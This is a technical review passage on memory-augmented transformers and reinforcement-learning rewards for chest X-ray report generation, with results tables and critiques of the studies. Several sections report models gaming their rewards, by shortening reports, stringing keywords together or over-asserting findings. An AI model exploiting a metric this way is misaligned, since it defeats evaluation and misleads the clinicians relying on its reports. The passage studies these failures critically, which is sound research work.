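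*Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), however, finds two types of register in networks that generate images. Those with the longest vectors carry little information, while others respond to recognizable parts of a picture, such as a bird's beak or the jungle behind it. Attention sinks may also do more than absorb spare attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that process text, images and sound, the keys and values of sink tokens are small but structured, and that setting a single dimension of the keys to zero sharply reduces the attention these tokens receive. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to three interacting components. Other models have sinks without one or another of these components, so sinks must arise in more than one way,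 and a result from one architecture is weak evidence about another.

M2's slots receive nothing from the image, so they cannot do what the more informative registers do. They could still act as stabilizers, switches, or a store of general knowledge, and different slots among the 40 in each head could have different roles.

Designers still disagree about whether such additions are worthwhile. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for vision transformers, includes four registers in every model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows how to get a similar effect in an already trained network by editing the few neurons that produce the outliers. For language models, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a learned sink like the one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, a single learned score per head with no value vector. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention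 in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the learned sink out of their final design.

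## The M2 Transformer trained on chest X-rays and rewarded for factual reports

In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2020, published at a conference in 2021) applied M2 to radiology. They kept the learned memory slots but changed the training reward, which had been CIDEr-D for photographs. They rewarded reports for naming the same medical terms as the radiologist's report and for not contradicting it. Their models missed far fewer findings than earlier generators, but about half of the findings they asserted were absent from the reference reports.

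### M2 with X-rays as input

Miura and colleagues replaced M2's object detector with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network they had first trained to recognise the 14 CheXpert observations in X-rays.

They also had to combine the several images of a study. The encoder processes each image separately. For every word, the decoder runs cross-attention on each image and keeps the largest value at each position of the resulting vectors:

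$$C=\max_{j}\,\text{Attention}(W_qY,\;W_k\tilde X_j,\;W_v\tilde X_j)$$

Here $Y$ holds the text vectors and $\tilde X_j$ is the encoder's output for image $j$. If one entry of the result is 0.2 for the frontal view and 0.9 for the lateral view, the decoder receives 0.9. This max-pooling works for any number of images in any order.

Miura and colleagues tried one, two and three transformer layers and settled on one. The meshed decoder sums gated cross-attention over the encoder layers, so with a single encoder layer the sum has only one term. The X-ray version therefore has hardly any of the connections that had helped most on photographs. It keeps the 40 memory vectors, which total about 41,000 parameters.

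The training data were the findings sections of 152,173 MIMIC-CXR reports, with 1,196 more for validation and 2,347 for testing. Another 3,335 reports from Open-i (IU X-Ray) were used only to test how well a model trained on data from Boston works on patients from Indiana. Training took about ten days on one graphics card, with 32 passes through the data using cross-entropy and 32 more using rewards.

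### Self-critical training

Reinforcement learning avoids exposure bias by rewarding whole reports that the model has written itself. But scores such as CIDEr or clinical F1 have no gradient, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the text, and therefore the score, unchanged.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, solved this by adjusting the probabilities of sampled texts. For each image, the model writes two texts. One is a sample $y^s$, in which the program draws every token at random according to the model's probabilities. The other is the greedy text $\hat y$, in which it always takes the most probable token. With $r$ as the reward, the gradient of the loss is approximately

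$$\nabla_\theta L\approx-\big(r(y^s)-r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y^s\mid I)$$

Training makes the sample more probable if its reward is higher than the greedy text's, and less probable if it is lower. The method is called "self-critical" because it judges each sample against the model's own normal output.

Subtracting the greedy reward makes single gradient estimates much less noisy without changing the average gradient. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no net effect on average. If rewards always lay between 0.3 and 0.5, training without this baseline would raise the probability of every sampled report, and the model would learn only from the slightly larger increases for good reports.

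Suppose the model has written "there is" and gives "no" a probability of 0.3 and "a" a probability of 0.7. The greedy report continues with "a" and earns 0.4. The sampled report continues with "no" and earns 0.6, a difference of 0.2. The gradient for a token's raw score, before the softmax, is this difference times $p-1$ for the sampled token and times $p$ for any other:

$$\text{no: }0.2\times(0.3-1)=-0.14\qquad\text{a: }0.2\times0.7=0.14$$

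Gradient descent moves the scores in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 1, which is far larger than in practice, the score of "no" rises by 0.14, the score of "a" falls by 0.14, and the probability of "no" rises from 0.30 to 0.36.

If the sampled report had received a reward of only 0.1, the probability of "no" would have dropped to 0.22. It would have dropped even if "no" was correct and the low reward came from a mistake about the heart three sentences later, because every token in the sample gets the same factor. A findings section is several times as long as a caption and covers several organs, so the signal for any one statement is weaker than in captioning.

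Rennie and colleagues raised CIDEr on COCO photographs from 94.0 with cross-entropy training to 106.3 by using CIDEr as the reward. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) later got better results without extra computation by using a different baseline instead of the greedily decoded text.

### Rewards for medical terms and for consistency

Miura and colleagues' simpler reward, fact_ENT, compares the medical terms in the generated and reference reports. A program called Stanza picks out the anatomical terms and observations (the "entities") in each report, and the reward is the F1 score of the generated entities against the reference entities.

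Like BLEU, this reward handles negation poorly. "There is pleural effusion" and "there is no pleural effusion" contain the same entities, so the false sentence receives the full score. Miura and colleagues noticed that fact_ENT could lead a model to report too much disease, and added a check for contradictions.

The check uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For an entity $e$ in sentence $h$ of one report, the program finds the most similar sentence $\hat p$ in the other report by BERTScore. The reward fact_ENTNLI then counts the entity according to

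$$\phi(e,E)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } e\in E \text{ and } \hat p \text{ does not contradict } h\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat p \text{ entails } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the set of entities in the other report. Precision, recall and F1 follow as before. The middle line gives credit for paraphrases, because an entailed sentence counts even if its entities don't occur in the other report.

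The table shows both rewards for the two sentences from the earlier example, with "there is no pleural effusion" as the reference. It assumes that Stanza extracts "pleural", "spaces" and "clear" from the paraphrase, and that the inference model classifies every pair correctly, with the reference and the paraphrase entailing each other.

| Generated sentence | fact_ENT | fact_ENTNLI |
|---|---|---|
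| there is pleural effusion (false) | 1.0 | 0 |
| the pleural spaces are clear (correct) | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The inference model makes many mistakes. A model trained on MedNLI, a collection of 13,000 medical sentence pairs, classified only 53.3% of radiology pairs correctly. Miura and colleagues therefore used six rules to collect 6,000 pairs automatically from MIMIC-CXR. One rule labels two sentences a contradiction if the entities of one include all those of the other and one sentence is negated, as in "There are also small bilateral pleural effusions" and "No pleural effusions." Adding these pairs to the training data raised accuracy to 77.8% on 480 pairs labelled by a medical expert and a language-processing expert.

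The rules also determine which errors the reward can miss. One rule labels a pair of sentences neutral if they differ in a word such as "left" or "right", as with a new left effusion and a worsened right one. A neutral label does not cancel a matching entity, so a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side still earns credit for "pleural" and "effusion". The entailment rule is loose as well. In its published example, "The heart is mildly enlarged" entails "The heart appears again mild-to-moderately enlarged", even though the second sentence allows for greater enlargement and implies that it was seen before.

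The final training loss combines three terms:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{NLL}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{RL-NLG}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{RL-FACT}}$$

$L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The other two terms are self-critical losses, one rewarding a general text score (CIDEr-D or BERTScore) and the other rewarding factual accuracy. The three weights are 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, in that order. Runs without a factual reward weight the cross-entropy loss at 0.01 and the text-score loss at 0.99.

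The cross-entropy term keeps the text close to normal radiology prose. It matters more than you would expect from its weight, because the self-critical losses are also multiplied by a reward difference. If the sampled report's reward is 0.02 higher than the greedy report's, the loss on each sampled token is multiplied by 0.495 × 0.02, or about 0.01, which is about the same as the weight on cross-entropy.

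### More findings, right and wrong

The table gives the results on the MIMIC-CXR test set. Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy are micro-averaged over the usual five findings, as labelled by CheXbert. CNN-RNN² is an earlier recurrent network trained with a reward based directly on clinical labels.

| Model and training | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-RNN² | 7.6 | 66.4 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 79.0 |
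| R2Gen | 8.6 | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 | 73.9 |
| M2, cross-entropy only | 10.5 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 76.5 |
| M2, CIDEr-D | 13.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 76.9 |
| M2, BERTScore | 12.2 | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 74.4 |
| M2, BERTScore and fact_ENT | 11.1 | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 74.2 |
| M2, BERTScore and fact_ENTNLI | 11.4 | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 77.1 |

The best M2 models beat R2Gen by 22.1 points of F1, the improvement reported in the paper's abstract. M2 with plain cross-entropy accounts for 10.1 of those points, the BERTScore reward adds 10.2, and the factual rewards add the remaining 1.8. Miura and colleagues always combined the factual rewards with BERTScore, so their results don't show what a factual reward achieves alone.

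The models trained with the two factual rewards have the same F1 but differ in precision and recall. The five findings occur 2,713 times in the reference reports. The model with fact_ENT asserted about 4,290 findings, as calculated from its precision and recall, and some 2,300 of them were absent from the references, or almost one per report. By the same calculation, the model with fact_ENTNLI asserted about 3,510, of which some 1,750 were absent. The check for contradictions removed roughly 560 unsupported findings and lost about 220 correct ones. Some of the unsupported findings may be visible in the image, since radiologists miss things or leave them out, but that can hardly explain half of them.

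F1 ignores correct negatives, so it does not measure how damaging these assertions are. A program that never mentioned any of the five findings would have an F1 of zero but an accuracy of 76.9%. That is higher than the 74.2% of M2 with fact_ENT, and only 0.2 points below M2 with fact_ENTNLI. On Open-i, where disease is rarer, the program's accuracy would be 96.1%, and none of the tested models did better. A radiologist who has to delete false findings from a draft report may find the trade-off worse than they would expect from an F1 of 56.7.

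The Open-i results are also the clearest evidence against using text overlap as a reward. Training with CIDEr-D raised the CIDEr score from 64.4 to 97.2 but lowered clinical F1 from 37.8 to 32.2. Training with BERTScore instead raised F1 to 47.2, and F1 reached 48.3 when fact_ENT was added to BERTScore and 47.8 when fact_ENTNLI was added.

Averaging over five findings hides large losses for other findings. Of 424 test reports with pneumonia, the model with fact_ENTNLI identified none, while the one with fact_ENT identified 17%. Recall for pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, was 34.6% with BERTScore alone, but 12.8% and 10.3% after adding fact_ENT and fact_ENTNLI, respectively. Even within the five findings, recall for consolidation fell from 18.5% to 5.7% and 3.2%, respectively. Miura and colleagues caution that many findings outside the main five are rare and harder for the labeller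 to extract, but pneumonia was more than twice as common in the test set as consolidation. The models may leave pneumonia out because radiologists usually mention it with reservations, so a definite statement in either direction risks a contradiction.

### The radiologists' comparison

Two board-certified radiologists compared reports generated by M2 and R2Gen with 100 randomly chosen reference reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set, and judged which model's report was factually closer to the reference. They preferred M2 in 36.5% of the comparisons and R2Gen in 12.0%, and saw no difference in the other 51.5%.

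The radiologists preferred M2's report in three out of four of the comparisons that weren't ties. Miura and colleagues attribute the many ties to normal X-rays, for which both models wrote similar reports, and to difficult X-rays, on which both made mistakes. The M2 version in this comparison had only the BERTScore reward, so the result supports M2 over R2Gen but isn't evidence for fact_ENT or fact_ENTNLI. It also doesn't measure how well either report described the image, because the radiologists judged similarity to the reference.

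Miura and colleagues checked whether their rewards could stand in for a clinical labeller when none is available. They ranked the BERTScore-trained model's reports by each score and by clinical accuracy according to CheXbert, then measured how closely the rankings agreed using Spearman correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. CIDEr-D reached 0.034, BLEU-4 0.092, BERTScore 0.155, fact_ENT 0.196 and fact_ENTNLI 0.255. The two factual rewards, fact_ENT and fact_ENTNLI, correlated best with clinical accuracy, but even the highest value is weak. Such a reward can still improve a model on average over thousands of updates, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular report is right.

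### Does memory explain the lead over R2Gen?

When trained with cross-entropy alone, M2 scored 44.7 and R2Gen scored 34.6. Miura and colleagues found this "a little surprising" because both are transformers trained with the same loss. They assumed that an architectural difference, such as the memory in M2's encoder, was the cause. They did not train M2 without memory, so the assumption went untested.

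Other differences between the models could also explain the result, above all the image encoder. Chen and colleagues gave R2Gen a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. M2's DenseNet-121 had been trained to recognise the same 14 observations that CheXbert extracts, including all five in the F1 score. M2 also pooled all images of a study, whereas Chen and colleagues had tested R2Gen on single images. R2Gen also has a memory, in its decoder, so the comparison cannot show how a model with memory differs from one without.

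A later result from Stanford suggests that memory does not explain M2's performance. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) connected a DenseNet-121 directly to a one-layer decoder, without memory slots or a transformer encoder. Trained with cross-entropy on the same 152,173 reports, their network scored 44.8 on the same five findings, compared with 44.7 for M2.

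A network can evidently reach M2's score without memory, although this comparison is not a true ablation. The decoders also differ in width and other details, and memory could have made up for some weakness in M2. Memory had also added little on photographs. The image encoder is the more likely source of most of the ten-point lead, and swapping encoders between M2 and R2Gen would show whether it is.

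### Repetition and lost uncertainty

The example reports in the paper contain errors that the averages don't show. Miura and colleagues deleted repeated sentences from the printed examples to make them readable, but one report still states twice that the aorta is tortuous, and another has "The lung volumes are low" followed by "The lung volumes are present". Neither factual reward penalises a repeated true statement much, as long as its entities match.

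In another example, the radiologist wrote that mild edema "cannot be excluded", but the model with fact_ENTNLI generated "There is mild pulmonary edema". This states a possibility as a diagnosis, which could lead to treatment. The radiologist had also compared the lung vessels with those on an earlier X-ray, which the model never received.

Researchers still work around both problems. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which combines text scores with clinical rewards, describes a final step that deletes repeated sentences and any sentence shorter than three words. The paper also counts uncertain findings as positive in both training and testing, a rule that does not penalize a model for changing "cannot be excluded" to "there is."

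### The RadGraph reward

Delbrouck and colleagues replaced Stanza and the inference model with RadGraph, the model behind RadGraph F1. RadGraph was trained on 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 terms and 10,889 relations. Because its labels separate present from absent observations, the reward needs no extra check for contradictions.

They tested three versions, each an F1 over a set of items from the two reports. Take a report in which an opacity in the right lower lobe suggests infection:

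- RG_E compares terms and their labels. The opacity contributes the item (opacity, present).
- RG_ER also records whether a relation starts from the term, giving (opacity, present, 1).
- The strict version, written RG_ER with a bar over "ER", requires the type and target of each relation. The opacity contributes (opacity, present, *suggestive of* infection) and (opacity, present, *located at* lobe).

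As in Miura and colleagues' training, the loss weighted the factual reward at 0.495, BERTScore at 0.495 and cross-entropy at 0.01. On MIMIC-CXR, clinical F1 (CheXbert, five findings) rose from 44.8 to 59.4 with RG_E and 62.2 with RG_ER, but only to 51.4 with the strict version. A network without memory but with a better reward therefore beat M2, whose best score had been 56.7. On Open-i the lead was small, with 49.1 for RG_ER against 48.3 for M2 with fact_ENT.

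The strict version probably failed because it was too hard to satisfy. Only 20.4% of the relations in its reports matched the reference in full. A model that linked an opacity to the wrong part of the lung got no credit for finding it. Under the looser RG_ER rule, 38.7% of relations counted as correct, which gave the model more successes to learn from.

Two radiologists then compared the RG_ER model with M2 trained on fact_ENTNLI, this time with the X-ray in front of them. Delbrouck and colleagues chose 100 studies with plenty of disease, only five of which were labelled "No Finding". On average, both radiologists favoured the RG_ER model, although Delbrouck and colleagues note that its reports were not systematically better.

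The new reward made the model worse at conveying uncertainty. With cross-entropy alone, the model recovered 3.0% of the observations that the reference reports marked as uncertain. With RG_ER it recovered none, stating 30% of them as definitely present or absent and leaving out the rest. Uncertain observations are rare enough that a model can ignore them and still earn a high reward.

Delbrouck and colleagues kept BERTScore and cross-entropy in the loss because, they warn, rewards that only count terms lead a model to write ungrammatical strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis".

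### Clinical rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies reinforcement learning to much larger models that had already learned from general text and images. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of reports for each X-ray, and the group's average takes the place of the greedy report as the baseline. Report $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the factor

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

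Rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 give factors of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do rewards of 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. Dividing by the standard deviation makes tiny differences count as much as large ones, even when they are only noise in the score. Many versions add a penalty, called the KL term, if the model's probabilities move too far from an earlier copy's.

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) trained the same eight-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. RadCliQ combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of CheXbert labels, and GLEU is a text-overlap score related to BLEU. Clinical F1 in the table is the micro-averaged CheXbert F1 over 14 findings.

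| Reward | Clinical F1 | RadGraph F1 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 49.0 | 19.0 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 57.0 | 25.8 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 23.9 | 206 |
| GLEU | 56.0 | 25.3 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 93 |

When RadGraph F1 was the only reward, the model learned to exploit it. The reports shrank to less than half their length, clinical F1 dropped by 15 points, and RadGraph F1 itself barely rose. Gundersen and colleagues had used the strict version, the least successful of the three in Delbrouck and colleagues' tests, without a BERTScore term to keep the text coherent. When few detailed statements match, a model can score better by writing only the safest ones. The table also shows a surprisingly good result for GLEU, which doesn't use medical knowledge but came within a point of the clinical composite.

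Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, found a different way of gaming RadGraph F1. Their model strung together common medical keywords, and the incoherent text could score higher than a readable, more useful report. CheXpert F1 was a worse reward, because scores varied so much within a group that training collapsed early.

They went back to BLEU-4 as the reward. Before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and CheXpert F1 agreed in 75.6% of cases on whether to push a sampled report up or down. The final model's CheXpert F1 over 14 findings was 0.506, up from 0.474 before the reward stage. (Different labellers and sets of findings make this incomparable with M2's 56.7.)

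These results complicate the case for factual rewards. In 2020, the text-overlap reward CIDEr-D made M2's reports less accurate on patients from another state, but in 2025 and 2026 text-overlap rewards improved newer models' clinical scores. One likely reason is that the newer models start out much stronger. If a model already gets most statements right, the samples worded most like the radiologist's report also tend to be the most accurate. But both recent comparisons used MIMIC-CXR, where the reports share one hospital's phrases, so they don't rule out the loss of accuracy seen with M2 on Open-i.

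Other groups mix several rewards, which makes each harder to exploit. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained Microsoft's UniRG-CXR on more than 560,000 studies in two steps. The reward in the first step weights BERTScore at 0.370, the similarity of CheXbert labels at 0.253 and RadGraph F1 at 0.377. The second step adds a reward of $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of errors that a language model counts in the report. Without this added reward, clinical errors per report did not fall consistently during training.

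Four radiologists checked the reports against the X-rays. UniRG-CXR averaged 0.29 clinically significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions per report, while OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 averaged 0.49 and 0.98. The rewards seem to have reduced false findings more than omissions, the reverse of the pattern in M2. Counting errors of all kinds, the two models were close, with 2.49 per report for UniRG-CXR and 2.58 for GPT-5.

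A remaining weakness is that the reward is a single number for the whole report. Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025), in *EditGRPO*, insert corrected sentences into the model's own samples during training, which raised clinical scores by an average of 3.4% over four datasets. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) argues that report-level rewards give too little feedback on individual abnormalities, and that finer-grained rewards still don't ensure that the network represents an abnormality in the image well. It therefore trains the visual features for difficult abnormalities directly.

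The RadGraph reward is still used. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages all three versions and combines them with CheXbert rewards that give rare findings more weight. With such weights, a model that never mentioned pneumothorax would lose more reward than it did under fact_ENTNLI.

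## R2Gen and its successors: memory in the decoder

R2Gen, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2020, has a memory that changes with every word of the report, whereas M2's memory slots are the same for every patient. R2Gen beat a plain transformer on both text-overlap scores and clinical F1, and several later generators build on it. It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from the memory, because few experiments on chest X-rays have removed only the memory.

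R2Gen uses a standard image network and transformer encoder but adds a relational memory to the decoder. This memory has three slots of 512 numbers each. Unlike M2's slots, which hold what the network learned in training, they hold traces of the report R2Gen is writing. R2Gen learns the rule for updating them during training.

Chen and colleagues point out that "The lungs are clear bilaterally" and "no evidence of focal consolidation, or pleural effusion" tend to appear together, and wanted a component that would learn such sequences.

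### One update of the memory

Let $M_{t-1}$ be the memory matrix, with one slot per row, and $y_{t-1}$ the vector of the word that the decoder has just written. The update begins with attention. The slots supply the queries, and the slots and the new word together supply the keys and values:

$$Q=M_{t-1}W_q,\quad K=[M_{t-1};y_{t-1}]W_k,\quad V=[M_{t-1};y_{t-1}]W_v,\quad Z=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

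Each slot thus divides its attention among four vectors, the three slots and the word. After "effusion", one slot might take in much of the new word while another mostly keeps to the old contents. A small network $f$ then turns the result into a candidate for the new memory:

$$\tilde M_t=f(Z+M_{t-1})+Z+M_{t-1}$$

Two gates decide how much of the old memory stays and how much of the candidate enters:

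$$G^f_t=Y_{t-1}W^f+\tanh(M_{t-1})U^f,\qquad G^i_t=Y_{t-1}W^i+\tanh(M_{t-1})U^i$$

$$M_t=\sigma(G^f_t)\odot M_{t-1}+\sigma(G^i_t)\odot\tanh(\tilde M_t)$$

$Y_{t-1}$ is the word's vector repeated once for each slot, and $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.5 and its candidate, after $\tanh$, is 0.9. If the inputs to the forget gate and the input gate are 2 and −1, the gates are 0.88 and 0.27. The new entry is then 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.9, or 0.68.

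The forget gate largely determines how far back the memory reaches. If it stayed at 0.88, only 28% of an entry's original value would survive ten words through the gate, and almost nothing would survive the 53 words of an average training report. At 0.99, 59% would survive all 53. The gates and the added copies of $M_{t-1}$ also make training more stable, because the gradient passes back through one update per word and could otherwise vanish or explode.

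### How the memory affects the next word

The memory acts through layer normalization. A transformer regularly rescales its vectors by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation $v$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$. Normally both stay fixed after training. R2Gen joins the memory slots into one vector of 1,536 numbers, from which two small networks calculate a correction to each:

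$$f_{\text{mcln}}(r)=(\gamma+\Delta\gamma_t)\odot\frac{r-\mu}{v}+(\beta+\Delta\beta_t)$$

For example, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, an ordinary layer passes on a rescaled entry of 0.8 unchanged. If the memory adds 0.5 to $\gamma$ and −0.2 to $\beta$, the layer passes on $1.5 \times 0.8 - 0.2 = 1.0$.

Each of the three decoder layers contains three of these normalizations. The output of the first is the query for cross-attention, so the memory can affect which image regions the decoder attends to after a given phrase. Chen and colleagues fed the memory in only through the normalizations so that it would not disturb the rest of the decoder.

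The memory update formula contains no image features. The memory depends only on the words written so far, which the decoder can already read through self-attention. It therefore adds no evidence about the patient, although it may make the usual pattern of a report easier to learn. It also stores the decoder's mistakes, because wrong words update it in the same way as correct ones.

### What the memory added in R2Gen

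Chen and colleagues compared three versions on MIMIC-CXR and averaged the scores over five training runs. The middle version has the memory but not the new normalization, and joins the memory to the decoder's output just before the last step. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from the CheXpert labeller's labels for all 14 observations.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
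| Plain transformer | 0.090 | 0.331 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| With memory | 0.095 | 0.325 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| With memory and normalization (R2Gen) | 0.103 | 0.333 | 0.273 | 0.276 |

The F1 appears to be a macro-average, since it differs from 0.300, the harmonic mean of R2Gen's overall precision and recall. It therefore can't be compared with the 34.6 that Miura and colleagues measured for R2Gen on five findings.

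Nearly all the clinical gain is in recall. Precision fell slightly with memory alone and returned to the plain transformer's level when the normalization was added. R2Gen recovers more of the radiologist's findings than the plain transformer, but the findings it reports are no more likely to be correct.

Length could explain part of this. The plain transformer's reports are too short, and R2Gen's are closer to the length of the radiologists' reports. A longer report has more chances to mention a finding, and it also loses less to BLEU's penalty for short texts. Against 66-word references, reports of 50 words keep 73% of their BLEU score and reports of 55 words keep 82%. Those five extra words would raise BLEU-4 by 13% even if the word sequences matched no better, and R2Gen's whole improvement in BLEU-4 is 14%. (The lengths of 50 and 55 are invented for illustration.)

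The number of memory slots mattered little. With one, two, three and four slots, BLEU-1 was 0.350, 0.355, 0.360 and 0.354, so one slot gave nearly all of the gain over the plain transformer's 0.314. Three slots also did best on BLEU-2 and METEOR, and four did best on ROUGE-L. But the same three-slot model averaged only 0.353 on BLEU-1 in the main experiment, so chance could account for most of these differences.

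Each memory slot also adds about 4.7 million parameters to the network, almost none of them in the slot itself. The nine normalizations each have two correction networks, and every extra slot widens the input of all 18 networks by 512 numbers, which adds 512 × 512 weights to each. R2Gen with three slots has 86.1 million parameters, and the experiment did not include a plain transformer of the same size.

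On IU X-Ray, BLEU-4 rose from 0.135 to 0.165, and the average gain across all text-overlap scores was 17.6%, compared with 12.1% on MIMIC-CXR. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger on IU X-Ray because its reports follow more consistent patterns. That explanation would fit a memory that mainly improves phrasing.

### Why rare findings go missing

Consolidation appeared in 3.9% of the MIMIC-CXR training data and 6.3% of the test reports, but R2Gen reported it in only 2.9% of the reports it generated for the test set. Even if all of those findings were correct, R2Gen found fewer than half of the cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the training data and compare the outcome to majority voting.

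This happens because a network that minimizes cross-entropy learns to give each continuation about the probability it has among similar training cases. Suppose an X-ray has a hazy patch that is ten times as common in patients with consolidation as in those without. If 3.9% of training cases have consolidation, its probability given the patch is still only 29%. A decoder that picks the most probable text will write "no focal consolidation" for every such patient and miss the 29% who have it. For consolidation to become more likely than not, the patch would have to be about 25 times as common in patients with consolidation. At the test set's rate of 6.3%, a factor of 15 would be enough, so a model that has learned the training rate underestimates the probability of consolidation in test patients.

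Differences in wording make the problem worse, because the decoder compares the probabilities of texts, not of diagnoses. Radiologists describe a clear lung in a few stock sentences, but their descriptions of an abnormal one vary with the size and location of the finding and their degree of doubt. If the network gives consolidation a total probability of 0.6, split evenly over three wordings, each gets 0.2 and ranks below a single normal sentence with 0.4. R2Gen's memory doesn't correct this, and could make normal sentences even more likely because it learns which phrases usually follow each other.

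In an extreme case, the image hardly matters. In *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021) compared such models with one that receives no X-ray. On IU X-Ray, the image-free model reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91, while Show, Attend and Tell, an older captioning network, reached 0.877. When they shuffled that network's reports among the patients, its accuracy fell only to 0.862, which was not a statistically significant drop. Accuracy favours normal reports when few patients in a collection have disease, but the image-free model also scored higher on BLEU-4 and METEOR.

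### R2GenCMN: one memory for images and text

*Cross-modal Memory Networks for Radiology Report Generation* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced R2Gen's successor, R2GenCMN. It moves the memory so that image features as well as words query a single matrix of 2,048 learned vectors. Like M2's slots, these vectors are fixed after training.

For an image region with vector $x$ and memory vectors $m_i$, the network calculates

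$$D_i=\frac{(xW_q)(m_iW_k)^T}{\sqrt d},\qquad r_x=\sum_{i\in\text{top }32}w_i\,m_iW_v$$

For each image region, the model keeps only the 32 memory vectors with the highest scores $D_i$, converts those scores into weights $w_i$ with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. It processes words with the same steps and matrices. The averages $r_x$ for regions go to the encoder, and those for words go to the decoder.

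Ideally, the model will select similar memory vectors for the word "lung" and the image region showing the lungs, although no label in the training data connects them. Chen and colleagues show one example in which this happens, for the lungs and for the hemidiaphragms (the two halves of the diaphragm), but one example doesn't show how often it happens.

To test whether sharing one memory between images and text helped, they also trained a version with a separate memory for each. On MIMIC-CXR, BLEU-4 was 0.090 without memory, 0.100 with separate memories and 0.106 with the shared one. F1 over the 14 CheXpert observations rose from 0.228 to 0.261 and then 0.278. Precision again changed little, from 0.331 to 0.322 and then 0.334.

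R2GenCMN is only slightly better than R2Gen, by 0.003 in BLEU-4 and 0.002 in F1, but it is much smaller. A memory of 4,096 vectors adds 3.34% to the plain transformer's parameters, which implies a plain transformer of about 63 million parameters. By that estimate, R2Gen is 37% larger than the plain transformer, while R2GenCMN, with 2,048 vectors, is less than 2% larger. So a model can match R2Gen's scores without its extra parameters.

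BLEU-4 improved as the memory matrix grew to about 1,024 vectors and then levelled off, and it fell when each query used more than 32 of them. The paper's explanations for such patterns are mostly guesses. It attributes larger gains on MIMIC-CXR to that dataset's large size, and a few lines later it attributes larger gains on IU X-Ray to that dataset's small size. Only the second claim fits the scores, which rose by an average of 19.6% on IU X-Ray and 13.1% on MIMIC-CXR.

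### The reinforcement-learning version

Qin and Song (2022), in *Reinforced Cross-modal Alignment for Radiology Report Generation*, trained R2GenCMN further with the self-critical method, using text-overlap scores as the reward. They also trained a plain transformer with the same reward but no memory, which is rare in this literature. The F1 again covers 14 CheXpert observations on MIMIC-CXR.

| Model | BLEU-4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
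|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 0.090 | 0.331 | 0.224 | 0.228 |
| Reward only | 0.104 | 0.325 | 0.267 | 0.271 |
| Shared memory only | 0.104 | 0.329 | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Shared memory and reward | 0.109 | 0.342 | 0.294 | 0.292 |

A change in training, with no change to the network, gave the same BLEU-4 as adding the memory and almost the same F1. The benefits overlap, since each change raised BLEU-4 by 0.014 on its own but the two together raised it by only 0.019. Both may partly fix the same weakness, for example reports that are too short.

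Five people familiar with radiology then chose the best of the generated reports for 100 X-rays. For correctness, they chose the full model 65% of the time, memory alone 21%, the reward alone 9% and the plain transformer 5%. Memory alone did clearly better than the reward alone, although their automatic scores were close. The four shares add up to 100%, so the radiologist's own report evidently wasn't an option, and the report chosen as best could still be wrong.

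The same research group ran all three ablations and apparently trained the plain transformer only once, then reused the results, which weakens the comparisons. The plain transformer's scores are identical to the last digit in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 papers, on both datasets. Qin and Song tuned the batch size and learning rates of their own models, so some of the advantage over the plain transformer may come from better tuning.

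### Memory slots with sparse attention

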